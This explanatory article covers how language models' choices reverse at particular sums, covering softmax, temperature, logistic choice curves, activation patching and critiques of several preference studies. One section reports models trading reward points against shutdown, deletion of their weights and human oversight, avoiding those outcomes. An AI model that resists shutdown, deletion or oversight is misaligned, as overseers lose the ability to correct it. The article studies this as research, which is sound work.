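# Why language models' choices flip at particular amounts: anchoring, round numbers and salient thresholds

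## Choices, costs and how a language model handles a number

A large language model is a program that continues a prompt by computing how likely each possible next piece of text is, adding one piece, and repeating. Companies sell these models as assistants, and some assistants now make decisions for their users, including decisions that weigh a sum of money against something else. Researchers study these decisions by changing the sum and checking whether the answer changes. In some experiments the answer reverses at a particular amount, and in others it shifts after an unrelated number appears in the prompt.

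In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) gave models the role of an assistant that makes every decision for a user. In one version, the user has just arrived for an appointment, and a notification offers a partial refund in return for waiting. The model sees the length of the wait and the refund in euros and cents, and must answer only "Yes" or "No". The researchers kept the wait fixed, for example at 60 minutes, and raised the refund from €0.10 to €1,000 in 100 steps, with each amount about 10% larger than the last. Other versions replace the wait with a long walk, a late food delivery or a painful electric shock.

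In an illustrative case, a model answers No at €4.60 and €5.05, and Yes at €5.54 and above. The natural reading is that this model values an hour of the user's time at a little over five euros. Cedro and colleagues use the term "price of inconvenience" for the amount at which the answer changes.

In that prompt the user waits and gets the money, but other researchers make the offer to the model itself. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, preface a task with the promise that success "will earn you a $1000 reward", and let the model choose between that task and another. Nobody pays the $1000, and *Artificial Effort* (2026) describes such promises as a "verbal offer" of money. In this literature an unpleasant task is one that models tend to avoid when they have an alternative, whether or not they feel anything. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in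 *AI Revealed Preferences*, give the choice a consequence by requiring the model to carry out the task it picks. *Social Priors* (2026) names tedium as the largest preference so far known from such work.

### Why researchers vary the amount

A choice between two options shows which one is preferred, but not by how much. To measure the strength of the preference, researchers can add a cost or a reward and vary it until the choice reverses. Economists have long done this with people. In *I Choose For You* (2026), human subjects went down a list of slightly different pairs of options, and the row where they switched showed the amount at which they were indifferent. The software filled in the rows above and below each click, so nobody could switch twice. A language model usually gets each amount in a separate prompt, so its choice can reverse more than once, and Cedro and colleagues have to assume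 that acceptance rises with the reward.

A second tradition comes from the study of animals. If an animal tolerates an uncomfortable temperature to reach better food, but only up to a point, that point shows how it weighs the two. Keeling, Street and colleagues turned this into a written game (*Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, 2024). The model is told to collect as many points as it can, then picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many. Picking 3 also brings "a momentary feeling of pain", whose intensity the researchers vary from 1 to 10. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (*Beyond Mimicry*, 2025) kept the game but replaced the pain with events that could concern a model more directly, such as shutdown, deletion or a cut in its computing hardware. They also wrote a version in which picking 2 earns free time.

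In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) had models move among four virtual rooms of letters to read and answer. In one condition, the room with a model's favourite topics cost 20 coins to enter, the rooms of coding problems and repetitive tasks cost 10 each, and the room of criticism cost 2. In another, the rooms paid coins instead, and the room of criticism paid the most. Tagliabue and Dung count it as evidence of stable preferences if one coherent ordering can explain how a model balances coins against topics. They note that this assumes the behaviour comes from preferences rather than from a tendency to please people or from safeguards the developer built in.

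Reading a reversal as a price also assumes that the number affects the model only through the quantity it represents. But a numeral is also text, with a certain length. It is more common in some kinds of writing than others, and it may match or differ from other numerals in the prompt. Suppose a model starts to accept at exactly €10, but the reversal moves to a quite different amount when the experimenter writes the same offers in cents. Then the experiment has not shown that an hour of waiting is worth €10 to that model.

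Such a mistake could matter in practice. Marks and Vollberg (2026) note in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* that the trading platform Robinhood lets customers authorise AI agents to trade on their behalf. A counterparty who knew that an agent's answer changed at a particular numeral could set prices to exploit it. The mistake also matters to developers who take models' own preferences seriously. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues for giving AI systems what they want when this takes few resources, partly to weaken unintended motives. Anyone who tries this has to know which preferences take few resources to satisfy, and an artefact of how a model processes numerals would be a poor guide.

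### From the amount to the answer

Before a language model processes an offer of 12 euros and 50 cents, a separate routine splits the prompt into tokens, the units of text that the model reads and writes. A common word is usually one token, while a numeral may be one or several, depending on the model. Each token has an identification number, but this number is only a label, so the label for "50" is not ten times the label for "5".

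The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Gemma-2-9B-it, the model that Bianco and Shiller (2026) examined in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, has 42 layers. Inside each layer, a component called attention carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and another, the multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at each position separately. The model computes the first token of its answer from the vector at the last position of the prompt. So anything the model has computed about the 12 euros, for instance that the sum is small for such a long wait, must reach that position to affect a one-word reply.

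From this final vector the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a raw score for how well that token would continue the text. A rule called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If u(i) is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that divides the logits, then

P(i) = exp(u(i)/T) / Σ exp(u(j)/T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A random draw from these probabilities picks the token. At temperature zero there is no draw, and the program always takes the token with the top score.

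For a choice between two answers, the useful quantity is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. The sum in the denominator is the same for both and cancels, which leaves

log [P(Yes)/P(No)] = (u(Yes) − u(No)) / T.

Suppose the logits are 14.2 for Yes and 13.2 for No (again illustrative). At temperature 1 the log-odds are 1, and among answers that are either Yes or No, about 73% are Yes. At temperature 0.5 the log-odds double to 2 and the share rises to 88%. When the two logits are equal, the log-odds are zero at every positive temperature, and the two answers are equally likely. Temperature therefore changes how often a model gives its more likely one-token answer, but not which answer is more likely.

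*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that softmax is equivalent to the random utility model, a standard account of human choice in economics, in which a person adds random noise to the utility of each option and chooses the one with the highest total. The logits correspond to the utilities, and the temperature sets the size of the noise. Economists have to infer people's utilities from many choices, but an experimenter can read the logits of an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, after a single run. The equivalence holds for any set of logits, however erratic, so it does not prove that a model has stable preferences. Buchanan and Foster treat stability as something to test, for example by checking whether an option keeps its value when it moves to another place in the menu.

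Logits belong to tokens, not meanings, so measuring a model's choices requires some practical adjustments. Many vocabularies contain several tokens for the same digit, such as "2" alone and "2" after a space, and Bianco and Shiller pool the logits of these tokens before comparing 2 with 3. *Social Priors* measures the probabilities of the letters A and B as the first token of the reply and runs every pair of tasks in both orders, which helps separate a preference for a task from a preference for a letter or a position in the list.

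Many commercial models give outsiders no access to their logits, so experimenters send the same prompt many times and count how often the model gives each answer. Keeling and colleagues asked 50 times at each level of pain and Cedro and colleagues five times for each offer, both at temperature 1. Counting answers at temperature zero would not show how strong a preference is, because a model that gives the same answer on every run may prefer it strongly or only slightly, as Huang and Liu (2026) point out in *When Every Choice Is Correct*.

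A model's choice curve plots the probability that it picks an option against the stated cost or reward. The switch point is the amount at which the curve crosses one half, which for a two-way choice is also where the log-odds cross zero. Keeling and colleagues, Mikaelson and colleagues and Cedro and colleagues all estimate the switch point by fitting an S-shaped logistic curve to the answers and calculating minus the intercept divided by the slope.

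Replies longer than one token are more complicated. If the prompt lets the model reason before it answers, the amount can reappear in the reasoning, and every sampled token can affect the outcome. The temperature can then shift the switch point as well. A reply that is itself a number may also take several tokens. Huang and Liu study models that write 17 as a 1 followed by a 7. They compute the probability of 17 by multiplying the probability of a 1, the probability of a 7 after the 1, and the probability that something other than a digit comes next. Because 17 and 15 share a first digit, the model chooses between them only at the second. The choice between 17 and 23 begins at the first digit, before the model has written the units digit.

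### Comparing models and looking inside them

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, which produces a base model. Further training to follow requests produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind behind most assistants. Given a question from a questionnaire, a base model may produce another question instead of the answer an instruction-tuned model would give. Comparing the two models helps show at which stage a sensitivity to certain amounts arose. If the base model already has it, the later training cannot be the only cause, though it may strengthen or weaken the sensitivity. Huang and Liu cite comparisons of this kind in which instruction tuning changed how often models pick particular numbers.

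Activation patching tests which internal step matters, which comparisons between whole models leave open. It copies an internal value from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes three runs. In the waiting-room example, the experimenter first runs the model on an offer of €50, which it accepts, and stores the internal vectors. The second run offers €20, which the model declines. The third run also offers €20, but the experimenter replaces the vector at one layer and one position with the stored vector from the €50 run. If the log-odds move towards Yes, that vector carried information about the amount that affects the decision.

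*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying activations from the run with the wanted behaviour into the other run shows whether a component is sufficient to restore that behaviour, while copying in the opposite direction shows whether it is necessary to maintain it. The guide recommends measuring success by the difference between two logits rather than by a probability, because probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold. Raising the log-odds of Yes from −0.5 to 0.5 increases its probability from 38% to 62%, while an equal rise from 4 to 5 increases it only from 98.2% to 99.3%. Reversals occur close to the threshold, so a large change in the answers may have a small internal cause.

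### Five candidate causes

Anchoring occurs when another number in the prompt shifts the model's later estimate or choice towards that number. A model may treat round numbers such as 10, 50 and 100 specially because people write them more often than neighbouring numbers and use them differently. A salient threshold is an amount that stands out because of a convention, a text the model has memorized or the prompt itself, such as a legal limit or a stated budget. Tokenization may cause a flip between two sums that are close in value, such as 999 and 1,000, when they are split into quite different sequences of tokens. A model may also represent amounts on a compressed scale, so that the step from €1 to €2 is larger on that scale than the step from €101 to €102.

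Several of these causes can act together on one answer. For example, €100 is round, often serves as a limit, and has one more digit than €99. If the model also represents €90 and €110 as similar in size, the log-odds may stay near zero across that range, and a small effect from any of the other causes is then enough to reverse the choice.

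## What makes a flip abrupt

A model's answer can reverse between one amount and the next because the log-odds jump, so that the model goes from clearly favouring one option to clearly favouring the other. It can also reverse because the log-odds have been moving gradually towards zero and cross it there, in which case only a small change in the log-odds separates the two answers. The Yes and No answers can look the same in both cases.

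### The width of a choice curve

For an amount x, the logistic curve that experimenters usually fit to the answers gives the probability of choosing an option as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b0 + b1·x))).

The log-odds are b0 + b1·x, so fitting this curve assumes that each extra unit of the amount changes the log-odds by the same quantity, the slope b1. The log-odds are zero at the switch point, x = −b0/b1.

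The slope, b1, also determines how quickly the choice reverses. At a probability of 90%, the odds are nine to one and the log-odds are ln 9, or about 2.197. At 10%, the log-odds are −2.197. Moving between these probabilities changes the log-odds by 4.39, which requires the amount to change by 4.39/|b1|, the width of the curve.

A flip is abrupt when the majority choice reverses within a very small change in the amount, relative to the range under study. A width of €2 is abrupt in an experiment that runs to €1,000 but not in one that stops at €5. The majority choice also reverses quickly on a steep but smooth curve, but the model then gives both answers fairly often at some amounts along the way. The experimenter needs amounts spaced more closely than the width, and enough runs at each, to tell such a curve from a true step. With 50 runs at an amount, the measured share has a standard error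 of about 7 percentage points if the true share is 50%.

Two other curve shapes are a problem because the formula still returns a switch point for them. A non-monotone curve may cross one half several times, but the logistic function can cross it only once. A flat curve never crosses one half within the range, and −b0/b1 then falls outside it. For GPT-5 and a threatened loss of capabilities, Mikaelson and colleagues report a switch point of 15.97 on a scale that ends at 10, which is an extrapolation because most of the model's answers never switched.

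Mikaelson and colleagues also classify their curves by numerical rules. They measure the share of runs in which a model picks its main option at each rank from 0 to 10, and how much that share changes between neighbouring ranks. A curve is a "binary switch" if it never reverses direction, covers at least 20 percentage points and has one step larger than 30 points. It is gradual if it never reverses direction, covers at least 15 points and has steps of similar size (a standard deviation below 10 points). A curve whose steps are all smaller than 5 points shows minimal change, and any other curve is unstable.

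These rules allow a more gradual fall than the name "binary switch" suggests. A smooth logistic curve with a slope of 1.4 has a step of more than 30 points, even though it takes about three ranks, nearly a third of the scale, to fall from 90% to 10%. The rules are very strict about reversals, however, because a single answer out of 50 in the wrong direction is enough to make a curve turn back.

### Temperature

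The temperature T divides the logits, so it divides both coefficients of the curve:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b0 + b1·x)/T)).

At temperature T, the switch point stays at −b0/b1 but the width becomes 4.39·T/|b1|, so halving the temperature halves the width. The table shows an illustrative model whose log-odds of Yes rise by 0.5 with every euro and reach zero at €10.

| Offer | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 | T = 0 |
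|---|---|---|---|---|
| €8.00 | 27% | 12% | under 0.1% | 0% |
| €9.00 | 38% | 27% | 0.7% | 0% |
| €9.90 | 49% | 48% | 38% | 0% |
| €10.10 | 51% | 52% | 62% | 100% |
| €11.00 | 62% | 73% | 99.3% | 100% |
| €12.00 | 73% | 88% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| Width | €8.79 | €4.39 | €0.88 | 0 |

At temperature zero, called greedy decoding, every curve that crosses one half becomes a step, whatever its slope. The last column would be the same whether this model's log-odds rose by 0.05 or by 5 per euro, although the widths at temperature 1 would be €88 and €0.88 respectively.

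An abrupt flip under greedy decoding is not evidence that anything changes abruptly inside the model. To check whether something does, the experimenter has to read the logits or sample at a positive temperature.

A test that uses logits can still miss an abrupt flip. Buchanan and Foster test twelve models for continuity, the requirement that preferences should not jump. They take one investment portfolio that a model ranks below a reference portfolio and one that it ranks above, move from the worse to the better in small steps, and check that the log-odds are at or below zero at some step and at or above zero at another. The models pass at or near the maximum rate, but a model whose log-odds jumped from −5 to +5 between two neighbouring steps would also pass. The test therefore shows that the ranking reverses, but not whether it reverses gradually.

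### Pain against points

The best-known choice curves of this kind date from 2024 and come from models that their developers have since replaced. In Keeling and colleagues' game, picking 3 points also brought pain. They counted a trade-off only if the majority of answers moved from 3 to a painless option as the pain grew. The slopes in the table are changes in the log-odds of picking 3 per point of pain, and the widths are calculated from the slopes.

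| Model | Slope | Width in scale points | Where the majority switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.79 | 1.6 | between pain 2 and 3 |
| GPT-4o | −1.61 | 2.7 | between pain 2 and 3 |
| Command R+ | −1.46 | 3.0 | between pain 5 and 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.18 | 3.7 | nowhere on the scale |
| LLaMA 3.1-405b | −0.86 | 5.1 | nowhere on the scale |

A model's choices can have a steep slope without flipping. GPT-4o mini's choices respond clearly to the pain level, but it picked 3 in only 28% of runs at pain 1, so there was no majority to reverse. For LLaMA 3.1-405b, the width of 5.1 points comes from a fitted curve that extends beyond the scale, so the data don't include the whole fall from 90% to 10%.

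Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes closest to an abrupt flip. It picked 3 in all 50 runs at pain 2, in 15 at pain 3 and in none at pain 4, but then picked it twice at pain 5 and once at pain 6. The reported width of 1.6 points depends on those last three answers, out of 500. Without them, only pain 3 would show a mixture, and the fit would have no best finite slope because a steeper curve would always fit slightly better. The real change could therefore be narrower than 1.6 points, but the data can't show whether it is because pain was tested only at whole-number levels.

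When Keeling and colleagues replaced the numbers with words, from "extremely mild" to "excruciating", Command R+ reversed its choice twice, so no single switch point can describe the curve. It picked 3 in every run at "intense", in 10% at "very intense" and in none at "extremely intense", then in 98% at "excruciating". The fitted slope is −0.55 per step, which gives a width of eight steps, longer than the scale itself. The fit therefore shows one gradual change, although each reversal happened almost entirely within one step.

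The researchers think the model did not register the intended order of the words. Claude 3 Opus's results also suggest this, since it refused to play in 76% of runs at "extremely intense" but in only 8% at "excruciating". "Excruciating" may read as less extreme because it lacks the word "extremely". If so, the flip back to points comes from the wording, and the model's aversion to severe pain need not have changed.

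Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus never picked 3 at any pain level on the numerical scale, so their curves were flat. Both had picked 3 in all 50 runs of a control game that did not mention pain, so their choice flipped between no mention of pain and the mildest pain level. Keeling and colleagues suggest that safety training may have imposed a blanket rule against pain that hides a graded representation.

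### Shutdown, deletion and a count of thresholds

Mikaelson and colleagues tested eight models, the newest from 2025, with six events each, giving 48 combinations of model and event. They added a rank of 0, meaning that the event does not happen. The slope was statistically significant in 23 combinations, and the switch point fell within the scale in 15 of these.

The researchers' "threshold-based" category requires not only a significant slope but also a curve that never turns back and at least a medium-sized difference between ranks 0–5 and ranks 6–10. Four combinations (8.3%) qualify. One more, which they call adaptive, shows a large, gradual change. The study counts these five (10.4%) as coherent preferences, though its introduction gives only the 8.3% for the threshold cases. Another 17 combinations show a weak trade-off, and 26 show none.

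Two of the four threshold cases are complete reversals from one rank to the next, both in response to a stated chance that someone will delete the model's weights. The published statistics are consistent with Claude Opus 4.1 always picking 3 at rank 0 and never from rank 1 upwards, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 always picking 3 up to rank 4 and never from rank 5. These patterns suggest different rules. Claude Opus 4.1 seems to separate no risk from any risk, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts deletion risks until they reach 50%. That is also the middle of the scale, so the scale's stated endpoints may have influenced where it flips. The fitted slopes, −4.61 and −4.63, don't measure how sharp the reversals are, because the best slope for perfectly separated answers is infinite and the fitting program presumably stopped at those values.

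The adaptive case is Gemini 2.5 Pro under a threat of losing capabilities such as internet search. Its slope is −0.72 and its width is 6.1 ranks, so the model trades points against the loss over more than half of the scale. This looks like the most graded preference in the study. But the prompt describes the scale in terms of shutdown, with 0 as "no shutdown time" and 10 as the longest shutdown imaginable, so it is hard to know whether the model weighed the shutdown or the loss of capabilities.

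Nearly half of the combinations (45.8%) count as unstable, partly because the rule allows no reversals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers in the earlier pain game would also fail this rule, because the share of 3s rose from 0% at pain 4 to 4% at pain 5. Other cases do look unstable, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's responses to human oversight. These ranged from 0% to 100%, but the fitted curve runs only from 84% at rank 0 to 7% at rank 10. The shares must have differed a lot from that curve, probably because they reversed more than once.

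Choices at the zero rank also reveal reactions to a word that have little to do with the stated amount. GPT-4o's curve for shutdown has a slope of −0.40 and a switch point of −5.56, which implies that the model picked 3 only about 10% of the time when the stated shutdown was zero. Mentioning shutdown was enough to steer the model away from the option with the highest reward, even though the prompt ruled shutdown out.

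### From a graded quantity to one answer

Bianco and Shiller's study of Gemma-2-9B-it suggests that a flat choice curve can conceal a graded quantity. In the pain game, the model almost never chose 3, whatever the level of pain. But linear probes, which are simple formulas fitted to the model's internal vectors, could recover that level. The best probe at the last position of the prompt accounted for 80% of the variation in the numerical pain levels. This figure may be too high, because Bianco and Shiller scored each probe on the same prompts they had fitted it to. Still, information about the intensity seems to be available inside the model even though its answers do not vary with it.

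To test whether such information affects the choice, they added a vector to the internal state at layer 15 while the model ran. The vector pointed from the average state under pain to the average state under pleasure. Without it, the logit of 2 exceeded that of 3 by 1.25, which makes 2 about 78% likely against 3. At full strength, the vector raised this margin to 2.19 when applied towards pleasure and lowered it to −0.31 when reversed, which makes 2 about 42% likely. Under greedy decoding, this last change would appear as a clean flip from 2 to 3, although the margin had moved by about 1.6. Small doses had practically no effect, so moving the margin that far took an extreme intervention.

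The evidence that this quantity normally drives the choice is weak. When Bianco and Shiller overwrote the state at that layer with the average pain or pleasure state, the margin did not change. Steering at layer 13 had the reverse effect. They examined only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, so the model may convert graded pain into a choice of digit in a later layer.

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, examined the internal vectors of another small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Their prompts asked it to choose between a short-term and a long-term option, and many stated a time horizon, anywhere from seconds to centuries. The researchers projected the vectors onto the few directions along which they vary most. The vectors clustered by time horizon, in order of length, so the model keeps some graded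 representation of how far ahead it should look.

The vectors separate by choice across the four tokens between the user's turn and the assistant's: an end marker, a line break, a start marker and the word "assistant". At the end marker, vectors from runs that led to the short-term option overlap heavily with those from runs that led to the long-term one, but by the word "assistant" they form two clean groups. Rios-Sialer and colleagues conclude that attention reduces the continuous horizon to a binary preference at this boundary, before the model has written anything.

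Some separation has to appear before the answer, because the runs are grouped by that answer and their log-odds must end up on opposite sides of zero. The plots show where the gap appears and how clean it is, but not that it causes the choice. The researchers' activation patching on 71 pairs of prompts shows that parts of layers 17 to 35 affect the preference, with the attention component of layer 24 the most important. The preference still changes gradually under intervention. A steering vector at layer 22 raised the odds of the long-term option by a factor of about 3.4 at the strongest setting before the output began to degrade.

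An averaged choice curve at one half can hide strong preferences that cancel out. Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered the same model $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of one to five years that only the smaller sum could meet. The model chose the larger sum in 47% to 53% of cases, even though it would arrive too late. Whether that sum was $100,000 or $500,000 made little difference. The researchers traced the even split to the order of the options. The model strongly favored one position on the list, and averaging over both orders produced the 50%. Only the log-odds of the separate prompts reveal this preference.

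### One edit, two prompts

Huang and Liu come closest to showing both a flip and the quantity underlying it. They asked Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30, where any number in the range was acceptable, and edited a single neuron in layer 29 just before the model replied. In one prompt, this changed the answer from 17 to 15. The edit ended before the model processed the first digit, which stayed the same, so the flip happened at the second digit.

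After the digit 1, the log-odds of 7 against 5 were +0.390 without the edit and −0.030 with it. The probability of 17 among the thirty candidates fell from 60% to 49%, and that of 15 rose from 40% to 51%. When Huang and Liu applied the edit at increasing strengths, the probabilities shifted gradually. The greedy answer stayed at 17 up to 87.5% of full strength and was 15 at full strength.

They then tried the 5% stronger edit on a new wording of the question. The log-odds of 7 against 5 fell by 0.36, from 10.93 to 10.57, which is similar to the 0.44 drop from the same edit in the original prompt. But the odds only fell from about 56,000 to one to about 39,000 to one, and the model still answered 17.

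The original prompt was far from typical because it began close to a tie. Before any edit, its log-odds of 17 against 15 were 0.39 from a tie, while the median distance across the 18 prompts was 19.8. The edit moved these log-odds in the same direction in all 18. Of the 199 combinations of prompts and interventions that Huang and Liu measured, only this edit to the original prompt changed the leading answer. They present it as proof that such a switch can occur and do not estimate how often it would.

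In a further test on the same prompt, Huang and Liu swapped stored internal values from two later layers between the edited and unedited runs. Putting edited values into the unedited run lowered the log-odds by 0.285, from 0.390 to 0.104, and the answer remained 17. Putting unedited values into the edited run raised them by 0.287, from −0.030 to 0.257, and the answer went back from 15 to 17. The two shifts were almost equal in size, but only the second changed the answer, because the edited run started about thirteen times closer to the boundary.

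Small errors matter just as much when predicting a flip. Huang and Liu used the average response of the other 17 prompts to estimate how the edit would redistribute probability in this one. The estimate removed 89% of the prediction error but still gave the wrong winner, because it put the answer 17 ahead by 0.11.

When a model chooses among thirty options rather than between Yes and No, a flip shows only which option came out on top. It doesn't show how the other options moved, or even whether the old favourite gained on most of its rivals. For example, the edit that displaced 17 as the top choice raised 17's log-odds against 23 by 0.40, because 23 lost proportionally more probability.

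### Inferring a change of value

A reversal at a particular amount therefore shows only that the log-odds changed sign between two amounts. If the log-odds vary smoothly, the model was close to indifferent on both sides of the flip. A model that refuses €9.90 and accepts €10.10 may value the two offers almost identically.

When a model is nearly indifferent between two options, something unrelated to the amount can also decide its answer. Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option to another place in the menu, or adding a third option that was plainly worse than the other two, changed how strongly models preferred one portfolio to another. The order of preference mostly stayed the same, and these changes affected the choice only when the model was close to indifferent.

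The slope determines how far such a disturbance can move the switch point. If something in the prompt adds a constant d to the log-odds, the switch point shifts by d/|b1|. Adding 0.42, the size of the neuron edit's effect in the original prompt, would shift the switch point in the pain game by 0.15 scale points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 0.49 for LLaMA 3.1-405b, which has a shallower curve. A steep curve therefore gives a more dependable estimate of the switch point, even though its sudden reversal looks more suspicious.

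In the game with AI-specific costs, Mikaelson and colleagues added one sentence telling the models that this was the final round, to see whether the models were protecting their chance to earn points later. The sentence lowered GPT-4o's switch point for human oversight from 7.34 to 3.82. Its original slope was only −0.57, so if the slope stayed the same, a change of about 2 in the log-odds would explain the whole shift. The new figure is rough because the researchers took only ten samples per rank in this condition. A shallow slope does not always make a switch point unstable, however. Gemini 2.5 Pro's switch points hardly moved, although several of its slopes were even shallower than GPT-4o's.

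To show that an amount is special in itself, an experimenter has to find an unusual step in the log-odds at that amount. Suppose a model's log-odds of accepting rise by 0.05 with every ten cents from €9.50 to €10.50, except between €9.90 and €10.00, where they rise by 2. The jump at €10.00 needs an explanation even if the log-odds are positive throughout and the answer never flips.

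## Flips that the measuring procedure creates

To find an unusual step in the log-odds, an experimenter has to query many amounts on both sides of it. A binary search needs far fewer queries. It starts with a low amount and a high amount that get different answers from the model. The program then queries the midpoint, keeps the half of the range whose ends get different answers, and repeats this until two neighbouring amounts remain. About ten queries narrow a range of a thousand dollars to a single dollar. But the search always ends at what looks like a sharp flip, even if the model's choices change gradually or follow no order.

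### Searching for the exact dollar

Rios-Sialer and colleagues used such a search, which they call the decision-boundary method, in another part of their work on time preferences. They started from a questionnaire that Kris Kirby and colleagues published in 1999. Each of its 27 items offers a smaller sum today or a larger sum after a stated delay. The scoring assumes that people discount later money according to

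V = A / (1 + kD),

where V is the present value of a sum A that arrives after D days. The discount rate k measures impatience, and money loses half its value after a delay of 1/k days. Kirby's control group had a k of about 0.013, which halves the value in 77 days, and patients dependent on heroin had about 0.025, which halves it in 40.

The researchers gave the items to two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The prompt assigned the model a persona, either an adult with a stable job or a patient in treatment for heroin use. In one mode the model replied only "now" or "later", and in the other it wrote some brief reasoning first. For each item, the researchers kept the immediate sum and the delay fixed and searched for the later sum at which the answer flipped, up to a cap of 20 times the immediate sum. A flip at the sum A implies a discount rate of

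k = (A/V − 1) / D.

If a model still answered "now" at the cap, they recorded that the item had no boundary.

In one item, the choice was between $47 today and a larger sum in 160 days. Qwen3-4B, in the role of the patient and with written reasoning, answered "now" when the later sum was $924 and "later" when it was $925. The switch at $925 gives a k of (925/47 − 1)/160, or about 0.117. At that rate, money loses half its value in less than nine days.

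A perfectly coherent chooser would also produce such one-dollar reversals, so they don't show that the model "lacks a coherent underlying preference function", as Rios-Sialer and colleagues infer. Someone with a constant k of 0.013 values $47 today as much as $144.76 in 160 days, so they answer "now" at $144 and "later" at $145. The researchers also used greedy decoding, which turns even a very gradual change in the log-odds into a step, so the one-dollar gap is the resolution of the search.

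Other results from the same experiment are better evidence of incoherence. A chooser with one fixed discount rate, k, should get the same k from every item and from both methods, apart from rounding. When Qwen3-4B gave one-word answers as the employed adult, the questionnaire's standard scoring gave it a k of 0.0025, which would make it far more patient than the human control group. The search found boundaries in 26 of the 27 items, with a median k of 0.018 and a maximum of 0.657. These results count against a single discount rate, though the model could have orderly preferences that follow some other formula. On the questionnaire, a single rate explained 89% of this model's answers, compared with 96% for the human controls.

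### Reasoning that contradicts the answer

The model's written reasoning in the $47 item is more troubling than the one-dollar gap. At both $924 and $925, the model wrote that it would prefer $47 today, justified this in nearly the same words, and didn't mention the later sum. Its final answer agreed with this reasoning at $924 but contradicted it at $925. In another item, the model chose between $14 today and $280 in 19 days. It again wrote that it preferred the money today, then answered "later". Since $280 is the cap for that item, the procedure could find a boundary only because the model's answer contradicted its reasoning.

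A contradiction of this kind doesn't show which part, if either, expresses a preference. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) prints a reply in which Qwen3-8B chooses between $20 and $30. The model reasons that it should answer "Indifferent" because it cannot receive money, but its final answer is the $30. Here the answer makes more sense than the reasoning. Still, the contradiction means that the written reasons can't be used to explain why the choice changed at $925.

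The extra dollar may also have changed the answer indirectly, by changing the reasoning the model wrote first. One text ends with staying on track with treatment and the other with covering immediate needs, and the model computes its final word from everything before it. An experimenter could test this by inserting the reasoning from the $924 run into the $925 prompt. If the answer went back to "now", the dollar would have caused the flip only by changing the wording of the reasoning.

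### Boundaries made from stray answers

A binary search assumes that the answer changes only once across the range. It never returns to a discarded half, so it cannot correct the error from a stray answer. Suppose a model's real switch point in the $47 item is $800, but it gives a stray "later" at $493, the first midpoint between $47 and the $940 cap. The search then continues only below $493. The model answers "now" to every remaining query, so the search places the flip between $492 and $493. The implied k is 0.059, whereas the real switch point implies 0.100.

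The search can also find a boundary where none exists. If a chooser answers "later" 10% of the time at every amount, the probability of at least one "later" in ten queries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A program that starts halving the range without first testing the cap would therefore report a boundary in about two searches out of three.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues report answers at the cap. Requiring a "later" there reduces this imaginary chooser's risk of a false boundary to 10% per item, which still gives an average of 2.7 over 27 items. Qwen3-4B had three boundaries in the condition that contains the $47 item. The match may be a coincidence, but three boundaries out of 27 items are too few to show that the model has a threshold.

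The location of the flip, $15 below the cap, is also suspicious. A search that started from $47 and $940 and rounded each midpoint down would end at $925 only if the model answered "now" to the first five amounts queried, which would be $493, $716, $828, $884 and $912. The imaginary chooser would do the same 59% of the time, so if it happened to answer "later" at the cap, its reported boundary would usually lie above $912. A real switch point could also lie there, and one answer per amount is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

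Greedy decoding removes random draws, but stray answers can still appear irregularly from one amount to the next. Repeating the query at $925 would return "later" every time, which would make the boundary look reliable even if that answer were stray. To test the boundary, the experimenter would have to sample at a positive temperature, reword the prompt or query several neighbouring amounts.

A missing boundary is also hard to interpret, because the model may be refusing every delayed sum or accepting every one. Answering as the employed adult with written reasoning, Qwen3-4B chose $31 today over $620 in a week. Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat such refusals as extreme impatience. But Qwen3-8B, answering as the patient, chose to wait 117 days for $54 rather than take $54 immediately, and its stated reason was that waiting would help with impulse control. If it also accepts every larger sum,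 that item has no flip within the range either.

### The order of the options

Reversing the order of the two options can move a switch point even if the amounts stay the same. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between a six-month and a ten-year payout. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 had earlier split evenly on this choice. Each model answered 960 prompts that varied the deadline, the size of the later sum, the labels, the framing and the order of the options. Order stability is the share of matched prompt pairs in which the model chose the same option in both orders.

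| Deadline | Order stability of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | Share choosing the later sum |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100% | 0% |
| 1 year | 6% | 47% |
| 2 years | 0% | 50% |
| 5 years | 6% | 53% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% |

At one to five years, this model favours the option listed first. If an experimenter always listed the six-month option first, the model would switch to the later sum between five and ten years, which looks sensible because the later sum arrives only after ten. If the later sum were always listed first, the switch would come between six months and one year. Both curves would be steep and would repeat perfectly on a second run.

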